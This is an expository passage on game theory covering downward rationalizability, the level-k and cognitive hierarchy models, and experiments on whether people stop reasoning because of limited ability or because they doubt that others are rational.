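The number k is only a label at first. Types 1 and above have the payoffs of the original game, while type 0 gets 0 whatever happens, so any choice is rational for him. Each player is certain that her opponent has a lower type than she does, and that a type-0 opponent would follow the anchor. Liu and Ziegler then assume rationality, common belief in rationality and common belief in these restrictions. They call the choices that survive these assumptions *downward rationalizable*.

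With an anchor of 5, type 1 names 4. Type 2 may think she is facing type 0, type 1 or a mixture, so she names 3 or 4. Type 3 names 2, 3 or 4, and all higher types may name anything from 1 to 4. A higher type can only gain choices, because she can believe she is facing more types of opponent, whereas more rounds of reasoning in rationalizability can only remove choices.

Everyone in this model can reason without limit. But type k behaves as though she stopped after k steps, because she would learn nothing new about lower-type opponents by reasoning further. Liu and Ziegler thus derive apparently limited reasoning from players' beliefs about their opponents.

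#### When the anchor is unknown

An outside observer may not know the anchor, so Liu and Ziegler collect all the choices that are downward rationalizable for at least one anchor. For every type from 1 upwards, these are exactly the justifiable choices, those that survive the first round of deletion.

To prove this, we start with a choice that is a best response to some belief. We can make that belief the anchor. Type 1 then makes this choice, and every higher type can make it too if she is certain that she faces type 0. In the undercutting game, for example, Ann can name 9 at any level if the anchor is 10. Conversely, every choice in the model is a best response to some belief, so it is justifiable.

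Someone who doesn't know how shallow players behave therefore can't use any of the later rounds of deletion. In an earlier version of the paper, Liu and Ziegler called this essentially an impossibility result for experimentalists. They also conclude that an auction or other market that has to work for every anchor should rely only on participants being rational, and not on what they believe about each other's rationality.

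#### Recovering the level-k model

Liu and Ziegler get the classic level-k model by requiring each type to be certain that the opponent is exactly one type lower. The table shows which numbers then survive in the undercutting game with an anchor of 5.

| Type | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 4 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **1** | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **2** | 1 to 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **3** | 1 to 9 | 1 to 8 | 2 | 2 |
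| **4** | 1 to 9 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 | 1 |

Before round k, type k has exactly the choices that survive ordinary deletion. In round k, her reasoning reaches the anchor, leaving her only the level-k choice. Liu and Ziegler prove this for all finite two-player games.

The table also shows how a real limit on ability would affect choices. A type-3 player who can manage only two rounds may name anything from 1 to 8, not just the 3 that a level-2 player names. A level-k choice requires reasoning all the way down to the anchor, so a clean pattern of level-2 choices suggests that people have particular beliefs about others, and not simply that they ran out of steps.

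If deletion leaves each player with a single strategy after k rounds, the anchor doesn't affect the choices of types k and above. In the undercutting game, this takes nine rounds, so type 9 names 1 even if the anchor is 10.

An anchor can also exclude strategies that deletion keeps. Schipper and Zhou show that every rationalizable strategy is a level-1 choice for some anchor. This result doesn't extend to level 2, as Liu and Ziegler show with the following game, in which Ann chooses the row.

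| | Left | Centre | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Up** | 6, 3 | 0, 6 | 0, 0 |
| **Middle** | 0, 3 | 6, 0 | 0, 6 |
| **Down** | 4, 0 | 4, 6 | 4, 6 |

Left is a best response for Bob only if he thinks Up and Middle are equally likely and Down is impossible. Ann plays Up only if she thinks Left is at least 2/3 likely, and Middle only if she thinks Centre is at least 2/3 likely. A level-2 Bob attributes a single anchor to her, and no anchor makes both choices best, so he never plays Left. Under rationalizability, Bob can be unsure whether Ann expects Left and will play Up, or expects Centre and will play Middle, so Left survives.

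According to Liu and Ziegler, a newer version of Brandenburger and colleagues' paper, now titled *From Anchors to Hierarchies*, contains a stronger example: a rationalizable strategy that no anchor can produce at any level above 1. By contrast, *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) extends the earlier result, that level-k choices are k-rationalizable, to games in which players have private information.

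#### Recovering the cognitive hierarchy

For the cognitive hierarchy model, Liu and Ziegler require each type to hold the model's beliefs about the shares of lower types. After k rounds, type k is again left with exactly the choices the model predicts. But these choices may have no connection with ordinary deletion.

Suppose the anchor in the undercutting game is 10 and more than half the population is at level 0. Players at every higher level then give 10 a probability above one half, so they all name 9. Ordinary deletion removes 9 in the second round, so no level, however high, behaves like someone who is rational and believes that others are. Liu and Ziegler give a three-by-three example with the same feature, and prove that it can't occur if the anchor includes only rationalizable strategies.

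### Does rationalizability survive?

The undercutting game is a counterexample to the claim that a sufficiently clever player will choose a rationalizable strategy, which is easy to confuse with rationalizability itself. Ann names 3 because she is clever and well informed, even though only 1 is compatible with common belief in rationality. This does not contradict the theorem about common belief in rationality, because Ann expects Bob to name 4 and so doesn't satisfy the theorem's condition.

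Defenders can go further with Liu and Ziegler's model, in which 3 *is* a rationalizable choice for an Ann of type 2. The model keeps common belief in rationality and only adds the players' beliefs about each other's depth to the description of the game. On this reading, the original analysis went wrong only because it left out something both players cared about.

Part of this rescue is relabeling. A person who names 5 without thinking presumably likes money as much as anyone else, but the model gives him constant payoffs so that his choice counts as rational. Liu and Ziegler say that this assumption simplifies the model and isn't essential, and that one could instead give type 0 payoffs that make the anchor optimal. Either way, "common belief in rationality" now covers people whom Bernheim and Pearce would have called irrational, or at least people with different payoffs.

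We can still apply the procedure, keeping the choices that are best responses to beliefs that fit what the players know and deleting the rest. But the prediction now depends mostly on the added beliefs. If we know that Bob starts from 5 and takes one step, Ann names 3. If we know that he starts from 5 but not how far he goes, she may name anything from 1 to 4. If we don't know where he starts, we can rule out only 10. Ann can't deduce from rationality where Bob starts or when he stops. This fits Bernheim's view in 1984 that expectations about others are often a matter of psychology, and extends it to a game in which he would have found a single rationalizable choice.

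Strzalecki, Brandenburger and colleagues, and Liu and Ziegler all assume that each player thinks the other reasons less deeply. This lets us calculate everyone's choices starting with the shallowest reasoner, but Ann and Bob can't both be right to think they are the deeper one. Liu and Ziegler note that their framework could also include players who think the other reasons as deeply as they do, or more deeply. If Ann thinks Bob may be her equal, she has to consider what he expects her to do, which depends on what he thinks she expects of him, and so on, with no shallower player to end the chain. Rationalizability began with this regress, which is still the natural way to describe two players who regard each other as equals.

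## Experiments on why reasoning stops

In most games, a person who cannot reason any further makes the same choice as one who could but doubts that others will. Asking people why they stopped doesn't help much because, as Friedenberg and Kneeland point out, a subject who has to report what she thinks another player thinks about her may start reasoning in a way she otherwise wouldn't. Experimenters have therefore looked for games, opponents and kinds of training in which limited ability and doubt lead to different choices. The results suggest that both are common, but they conflict on how much each explains.

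### What one choice can show

A choice that survives m rounds of deletion but not round m + 1 puts an upper limit on the player's depth of reasoning, because the player can't be rational and also have m-th order belief in rationality. It doesn't give a lower limit. In *Measuring Higher-Order Rationality with Belief Control*, Chen, Fong and Lin (2023) give an example in which two players each want to guess half the other's number. Someone who guesses 1, the lowest number allowed, may have reasoned through every round of deletion, or may simply expect the other to guess 2.

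Brandenburger and colleagues point out that the ceiling also need not match a player's level in Nagel's guessing game. When payoffs depend on closeness to the target, a level-1 guess of 33 survives two rounds of elimination and a level-2 guess of 22 survives three.

Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein introduced the 11–20 game in 2012. Two players each name a whole number from 11 to 20 and receive that much money. A player who names exactly one less than the other gets 20 more. Each number from 11 to 19 is therefore the best response to the number above it, and 20 is the best response to 11. Because every number is a best response to some other number, deleting those that are never a best response removes none of them. A choice of 17 looks like three steps of reasoning from the natural starting point of 20, but a person who names 17 may have any order of belief in rationality, and so may a person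 who names 20 without thinking.

### Ring games

Kneeland designed a game in which each order of belief affects a different position. Ann, Bob, Carol and Dan each choose one of three options. Each player's payoff depends on their own choice and one other player's. Ann's payoff depends on Bob's choice, Bob's on Carol's, Carol's on Dan's, and Dan's on Ann's. Dan has an option that strictly dominates his other two.

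Only one choice survives deletion in each position. Dan only has to be rational to find his. Carol must also believe that Dan is rational. Bob must also believe that Carol is rational and that she believes Dan is, and Ann needs one more order of belief.

Each subject plays two such games in each of the four positions. Ann, Bob and Carol have the same payoffs in both games, but the rows of Dan's payoff table are in a different order, so his dominant option has a different label in each game. This changes the surviving choice in every position.

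Kneeland then assumed that people don't respond to changes in payoffs further away than their reasoning goes. This *exclusion restriction* implies that a subject who is rational but doesn't think about Dan's rationality should choose the same option in both games when she is in Carol's position. With this assumption, eight choices can reveal an exact order and not only a ceiling. The shares below are differences between the cumulative percentages that Kneeland reports.

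| What the subject satisfies | Follows the change as | Makes the same choice twice as | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rationality only | Dan | Carol, Bob, Ann | 22% |
| First-order belief in rationality | Dan, Carol | Bob, Ann | 27% |
| Second-order belief | Dan, Carol, Bob | Ann | 22% |
| Third-order belief or higher | All four | None | 22% |

The remaining 7 percent were not rational even as Dan.

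The exclusion restriction is doubtful. Chen and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Lim and Xiong in which more than three quarters of subjects changed their choices between two identical ring games. People evidently change their minds, or break ties differently, even when the payoffs stay the same. The restriction also leaves out a person who responds to Dan's payoffs but doesn't expect him to be rational.

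### Rational and strategic reasoning

Friedenberg and Kneeland built their experiment around that kind of person. They call a player *strategic* if she has some theory of how to play. Maximising expected utility is one such theory, so every rational player is strategic. Dan might have a different theory, such as always picking an option that could pay exactly 6 because 6 is his lucky number.

A player's *rationality bound* is 1 if she is rational, 2 if she also believes that the others are, and so on. Her *strategic bound* is defined the same way, with "strategic" in place of "rational". Thinking about what Carol thinks about Dan takes the same ability whether the thought is about his rationality or his lucky number. So if a player's strategic bound is higher than her rationality bound, limited ability to follow such chains can't be why she stopped reasoning about rationality.

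The test uses ring games with four options per player. Friedenberg and Kneeland explain it with a two-player example, which we can set out for Carol and Dan. These are Dan's payoffs:

| Label in game 1 | Label in game 2 | Carol plays a | Carol plays b | Carol plays c | Carol plays d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **A** | D | 17 | 15 | 18 | 16 |
| **B** | B | 15 | 14 | 15 | 15 |
| **C** | A | 6 | 4 | 14 | 8 |
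| **D** | C | 12 | 2 | 2 | 10 |

Carol's payoffs are the same in both games:

| | Carol plays a | Carol plays b | Carol plays c | Carol plays d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Dan plays A** | 8 | 16 | 15 | 14 |
| **Dan plays B** | 14 | 4 | 17 | 6 |
| **Dan plays C** | 4 | 2 | 4 | 20 |
| **Dan plays D** | 18 | 10 | 4 | 10 |

Dan's dominant option is A in game 1 and D in game 2. If Carol is certain that he is rational, she plays b in game 1 and gets 16, and plays a in game 2 and gets 18.

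If she thinks Dan has no theory, she can't use his payoffs to predict his choice. She therefore expects the same from him in both games and makes the same choice in both. For example, if she thinks he is equally likely to choose any label, she plays d both times.

Now suppose she thinks there is an 80 percent chance that Dan is rational and a 20 percent chance that he follows his lucky number, which means C in game 1 and A in game 2. In game 1, b gives her 13.2 on average and d gives her 15.2, so she plays d. In game 2 she still plays a. Her choice differs between the games, so she must be thinking about Dan's payoffs, but she hasn't made the choices that certainty about his rationality requires. Friedenberg and Kneeland count this as a gap between her two bounds.

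When a pattern has several explanations, the researchers choose the one that minimizes the gap between the rationality bound and the strategic bound. If Carol plays b and then a, they assign her a rationality bound of 2, although she might have a small doubt about Dan. If she makes the same choice twice, they assign her a strategic bound of 1, although she might have a theory about Dan that happens to lead her to repeat the choice.

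In the full experiment, 295 undergraduates at University College London played online in all four positions of both games. They had to spend at least 90 seconds on each choice and learned nothing about the others' play until the end. Friedenberg and Kneeland excluded 27 subjects who played a dominated strategy and one whose choices didn't fit any strategic bound. The table shows how many of the other 267 had each combination of bounds.

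| Strategic bound | Rationality bound 1 | Rationality bound 2 | Rationality bound 3 | Rationality bound 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **1** | 39 | – | – | – |
| **2** | 36 | 21 | – | – |
| **3** | 17 | 17 | 4 | – |
| **4** | 40 | 46 | 3 | 44 |

The strategic bound is higher than the rationality bound for 159 subjects, or 60 percent of the total. Half of the subjects have a strategic bound of 4, but only about one in six has a rationality bound that high.

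Subjects whose choices all survived deletion would have earned an average of £13.31 per game against the choices that people in the experiment actually made, compared with £14.61 for subjects who also had a strategic bound of 4 but a lower rationality bound. Doubting the others' reasoning led to higher payoffs, as it does for Ann in the undercutting game.

### A model of the doubts

Friedenberg and Kneeland also proposed a *heuristic-beliefs model* of what people expect when they don't take others' rationality for granted. In this model, Carol thinks Dan may be rational or may follow a rule of thumb. He might choose the option with the highest possible payoff, the best worst case, or the largest sum of payoffs. In the experiment's games, all three rules rank his options in the same order, which in the example above is A, B, C, D, using the labels of game 1. Carol can divide the probability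 that Dan follows a rule of thumb among his options in any way, as long as no lower-ranked option gets more than a higher-ranked one.

The model fits 88 percent of the subjects who played no dominated strategy. This figure is informative because about three quarters of the possible pairs of choices in Carol's position conflict with the model. Subjects who responded to Dan's payoffs rarely chose those pairs.

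The model also predicts how behaviour changes with payoffs that should be irrelevant. About half the subjects played a second version of the games, in which Friedenberg and Kneeland rearranged Dan's inferior options but left his dominant ones unchanged. Deletion gives the same result at every step, but b followed by a can now be Carol's best response if she thinks Dan is at least 58 percent likely to be rational, compared with at least 77 percent in the original version. As the model predicts, more subjects made the surviving choices in the second version, and the share with a gap was 51 percent instead of 67 percent.

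Other ring games fit the same pattern. In Carol's position, the share of rational subjects who made the surviving choices was 76 percent in Kneeland's original data, between 48 and 57 percent in the two new versions, and below 18 percent in a 2021 experiment by Sprenger and Zhao. The share was lower in games that require more confidence in Dan. It is therefore risky to treat the 71 percent Kneeland reported as the share of people who believe others are rational, because different payoffs could have produced a much lower number.

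Because the three rules of thumb always agree, the experiment can't show which of them people have in mind. Friedenberg and Kneeland don't offer the model as a general solution concept.

### What the 60 percent rests on

The figure leaves out the subjects the method couldn't classify. Of all 295 subjects, 54 percent had a gap.

A more serious worry is that some of these subjects made mistakes. A subject who meant to choose the same option twice but slipped would seem to have a theory about Dan. Friedenberg and Kneeland used the second version to check this. If the changes were only mistakes, they should look the same in both versions, because Carol's payoffs are the same in both. But among subjects with a strategic bound of at least 2, 28 percent played c and then a in the original version, and only 1 percent did so in the second.

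This shows that mistakes can't be the whole explanation in Carol's position. The same test found no significant difference between the versions in Bob's and Ann's positions. At least 66 of the 159 gaps depend entirely on those two positions, because the subjects who showed them made the surviving choices as Carol. Lim and Xiong's finding about identical games is a reason to doubt some of these gaps. But random mistakes would have been spread over many pairs of choices, and subjects never chose many of the pairs.

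The word "believes" also matters a great deal, because it means certainty. The most common pair that counts as a gap in the original version is c followed by a. In game 1, c is better for Carol than b if she thinks there is more than a 1 in 14 chance (about 7 percent) that Dan will choose B rather than A. That much doubt is reasonable, since 27 of the 295 subjects in the experiment (9 percent) failed to choose the dominant option in at least one of the two games.

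A Carol with a 10 percent doubt about Dan's rationality is still reasoning about it in the ordinary sense. She has worked out what a rational Dan would do, considers it very likely, and insures herself against the alternative. With the same doubt in the second version of the games, she would choose b and a and count as certain of his rationality. The 60 percent is therefore good evidence that many people who depart from common belief in rationality can think further than their rationality bound suggests, but much weaker evidence that they expect others to be irrational.

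The experiment also concerns only one ability, following chains of "I think that you think". A subject who can do this may still lose track when she has to solve four payoff tables in a row.

### Thinking as far as it pays

Someone may also stop because another step isn't worth the trouble. Alaoui and Penta (2014), in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, an early version of a paper they published in 2016, model players who behave as if they compared the cost and the value of each further step. Let c(k) be the cost of step k and v(k) its value. The player stops at the first k for which

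c(k) ≤ v(k) and c(k + 1) > v(k + 1).

The cost represents a person's skill at this kind of thinking, and the value depends only on the payoffs of the game. If successive steps cost Ann 2, 4, 8 and 16, and each is worth 5 to her, she takes two. If higher stakes raise the value to 10, she takes three. Alaoui and Penta assume only that people's understanding of a game varies with the stakes as though they did this calculation, not that anyone actually does it.

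Ann may act on fewer steps of reasoning than she has worked through. In the 11–20 game, three steps take her to 17, but if she thinks Bob will name 20, she names 19. If she thinks he reasons further than she can, she names 17, her own limit. Players in this model can therefore believe their opponent is cleverer than they are, which the standard level-k model doesn't allow.

Alaoui and Penta tested this with an 11–20 game in which the bonus for undercutting is at least 20 and players who tie get 10 extra. They divided subjects by field of study or test score and told them which group their opponent came from. In some treatments, a subject played against a number that a member of the other group had chosen when playing someone from their own group. The subject therefore didn't need to consider what her opponent thought of her.

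Subjects chose lower numbers, which suggest more steps of reasoning, when the bonus was larger and when they thought the opponent more sophisticated. Their view of the opponent made more difference when the incentive to think was weak. Alaoui and Penta also fitted a version of their model with a single free parameter to one game from a well-known set of puzzling experiments by Goeree and Holt. The fitted model predicted behaviour in other, very different games quite closely.

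These results make it hard to infer a fixed level of ability from anyone's choices. But they don't fully separate how far subjects reason from what they believe about their opponents. Friedenberg and Kneeland object that subjects may expect science students to play differently without reasoning any further about them.

A larger bonus can also change a player's best response without any further reasoning. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 70 percent chance that Bob will name 11 and a 30 percent chance that he will name 13. With a bonus of 20, naming 12 gives her 12 + 0.3 × 20 = 18 on average, and her best choice is 20. With a bonus of 80, naming 12 gives her 36 on average and is her best choice. She would switch from 20 to 12 without reasoning any further. Alaoui and Penta's model avoids this because its players respond to one certain forecast at a time, but real subjects may be uncertain, as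 Ann is.

### Removing the doubt

If people stop reasoning because they doubt others, they should reason further once that doubt is removed. Chen and colleagues had 293 students at National Taiwan University play ring games and two-player guessing games against computers. The students read in the instructions that the computers tried to earn as much as possible, believed that every participant did the same, and believed that every participant knew this about the computers. The students also played the same games against choices that other students had made earlier.

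Doubt about other players affected students' choices. In Bob's position, 37 percent of students made the surviving choices against computers, compared with 23 percent against other students. In the guessing games, the share who chose the equilibrium number was 13 to 16 percentage points higher against computers.

But most students still showed at most first-order belief in rationality in the ring games against computers (194 of the 293, or 66 percent). When Chen and colleagues gave each student the lower of the scores from the two kinds of game, the share rose to around 70 percent. Over 97 percent of the students recognised the dominant option in Dan's position.

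In a 2020 experiment by Bosch-Rosa and Meissner, which Chen and colleagues describe, each subject chose both numbers in a two-player guessing game and received both payoffs. The equilibrium, with both numbers at 0, also gives the highest total payoff, yet 69 percent of subjects didn't choose it. Doubts about another player's reasoning can't explain this, because there was no other player.

Two other studies test for limited ability in different ways. In *Does level-k behavior imply level-k thinking?* (2021), Jin added ring games in which the players move one after another. According to Chen and colleagues, Jin found that limited ability held back about half of the subjects who showed first- or second-order belief in rationality, while the other half could have reasoned further.

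In *Reasoning about others' reasoning* (2020), Alaoui, Janezic and Penta gave some subjects, but not their opponents, a lesson in how to solve the game. If a subject had stopped only because she thought her opponents would, the lesson should have made no difference. Some subjects moved to higher levels, which suggests they hadn't understood the game well enough before. Friedenberg and Kneeland reply that this shows a change in ability but doesn't show whether ability had limited the subject's reasoning about *rationality*. A lesson may also give her new ideas about what untrained people do.

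These findings are hard to reconcile with a simple reading of the 60 percent. If half of Friedenberg and Kneeland's subjects could follow the deduction through four positions and were stopped only by doubt, the rate in Bob's position should have been far above 37 percent when the other players were perfectly rational computers. The Taiwanese students may not have trusted the instructions or thought the effort worthwhile. More likely, the experiments measure different abilities. Many people notice that a distant player's payoffs have changed and form some opinion about what follows, but fewer can work out the whole chain of deductions, even when every step is certain.

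### Is there a stable limit?

If ability sets the limit, the same person should stop at about the same point in different games. Georganas, Healy and Weber (2014), in *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication*, found no correlation between subjects' estimated levels in two families of games. Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues (2021) argue that the game itself can distort the order an experimenter measures, and they designed a new class of games, e-ring games, to avoid this. Chen and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.10 between their subjects' levels in ring games and guessing games.

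Chen and colleagues suspected that beliefs about opponents made a stable ability hard to detect. Against computers, 38 percent of their students had the same order in both kinds of game, compared with about 33 percent expected by chance. Against other students, 41 percent did, compared with 40 percent by chance. The difference against computers is small and narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance.

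Cognitive tests give somewhat clearer support. Each correct answer on a three-question test of resisting tempting wrong answers was associated with an increase in a student's order of about 0.6 in the guessing games against computers and about 0.5 in those against other students. Students who looked ahead in a separate decision problem also did better, while short-term memory made no measurable difference.

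Inconsistent levels may have causes other than ability and doubt. Liu and Ziegler mention a 2024 paper by Cooper, Fatas, Morales and Qi that points to a dislike of unknown odds.

### An opponent who thinks further

Most of these experiments classify people by how far they get along a single chain of reasoning, which leaves no place for a person who believes her opponent has gone further than she can. Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland (2025), in *Magic Mirror on the Wall, Who Is the Smartest One of All?*, propose and experimentally test a way to detect such players from their choices. In a 2021 draft, Halevy and colleagues described someone who thinks the others may well be rational but can't model them, and so can't predict what they will do.

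Chen and colleagues' data hint at how such a person might play. Chen and colleagues changed Kneeland's payoffs so that, in every position except Dan's, the safe choice, which has the best worst case, differs from the one that survives deletion. Among students who showed exactly first-order belief in rationality in the ring games, 42.5 percent made the safe choice in both positions that require higher orders of belief when they faced computers, compared with 24.4 percent when they faced other students.
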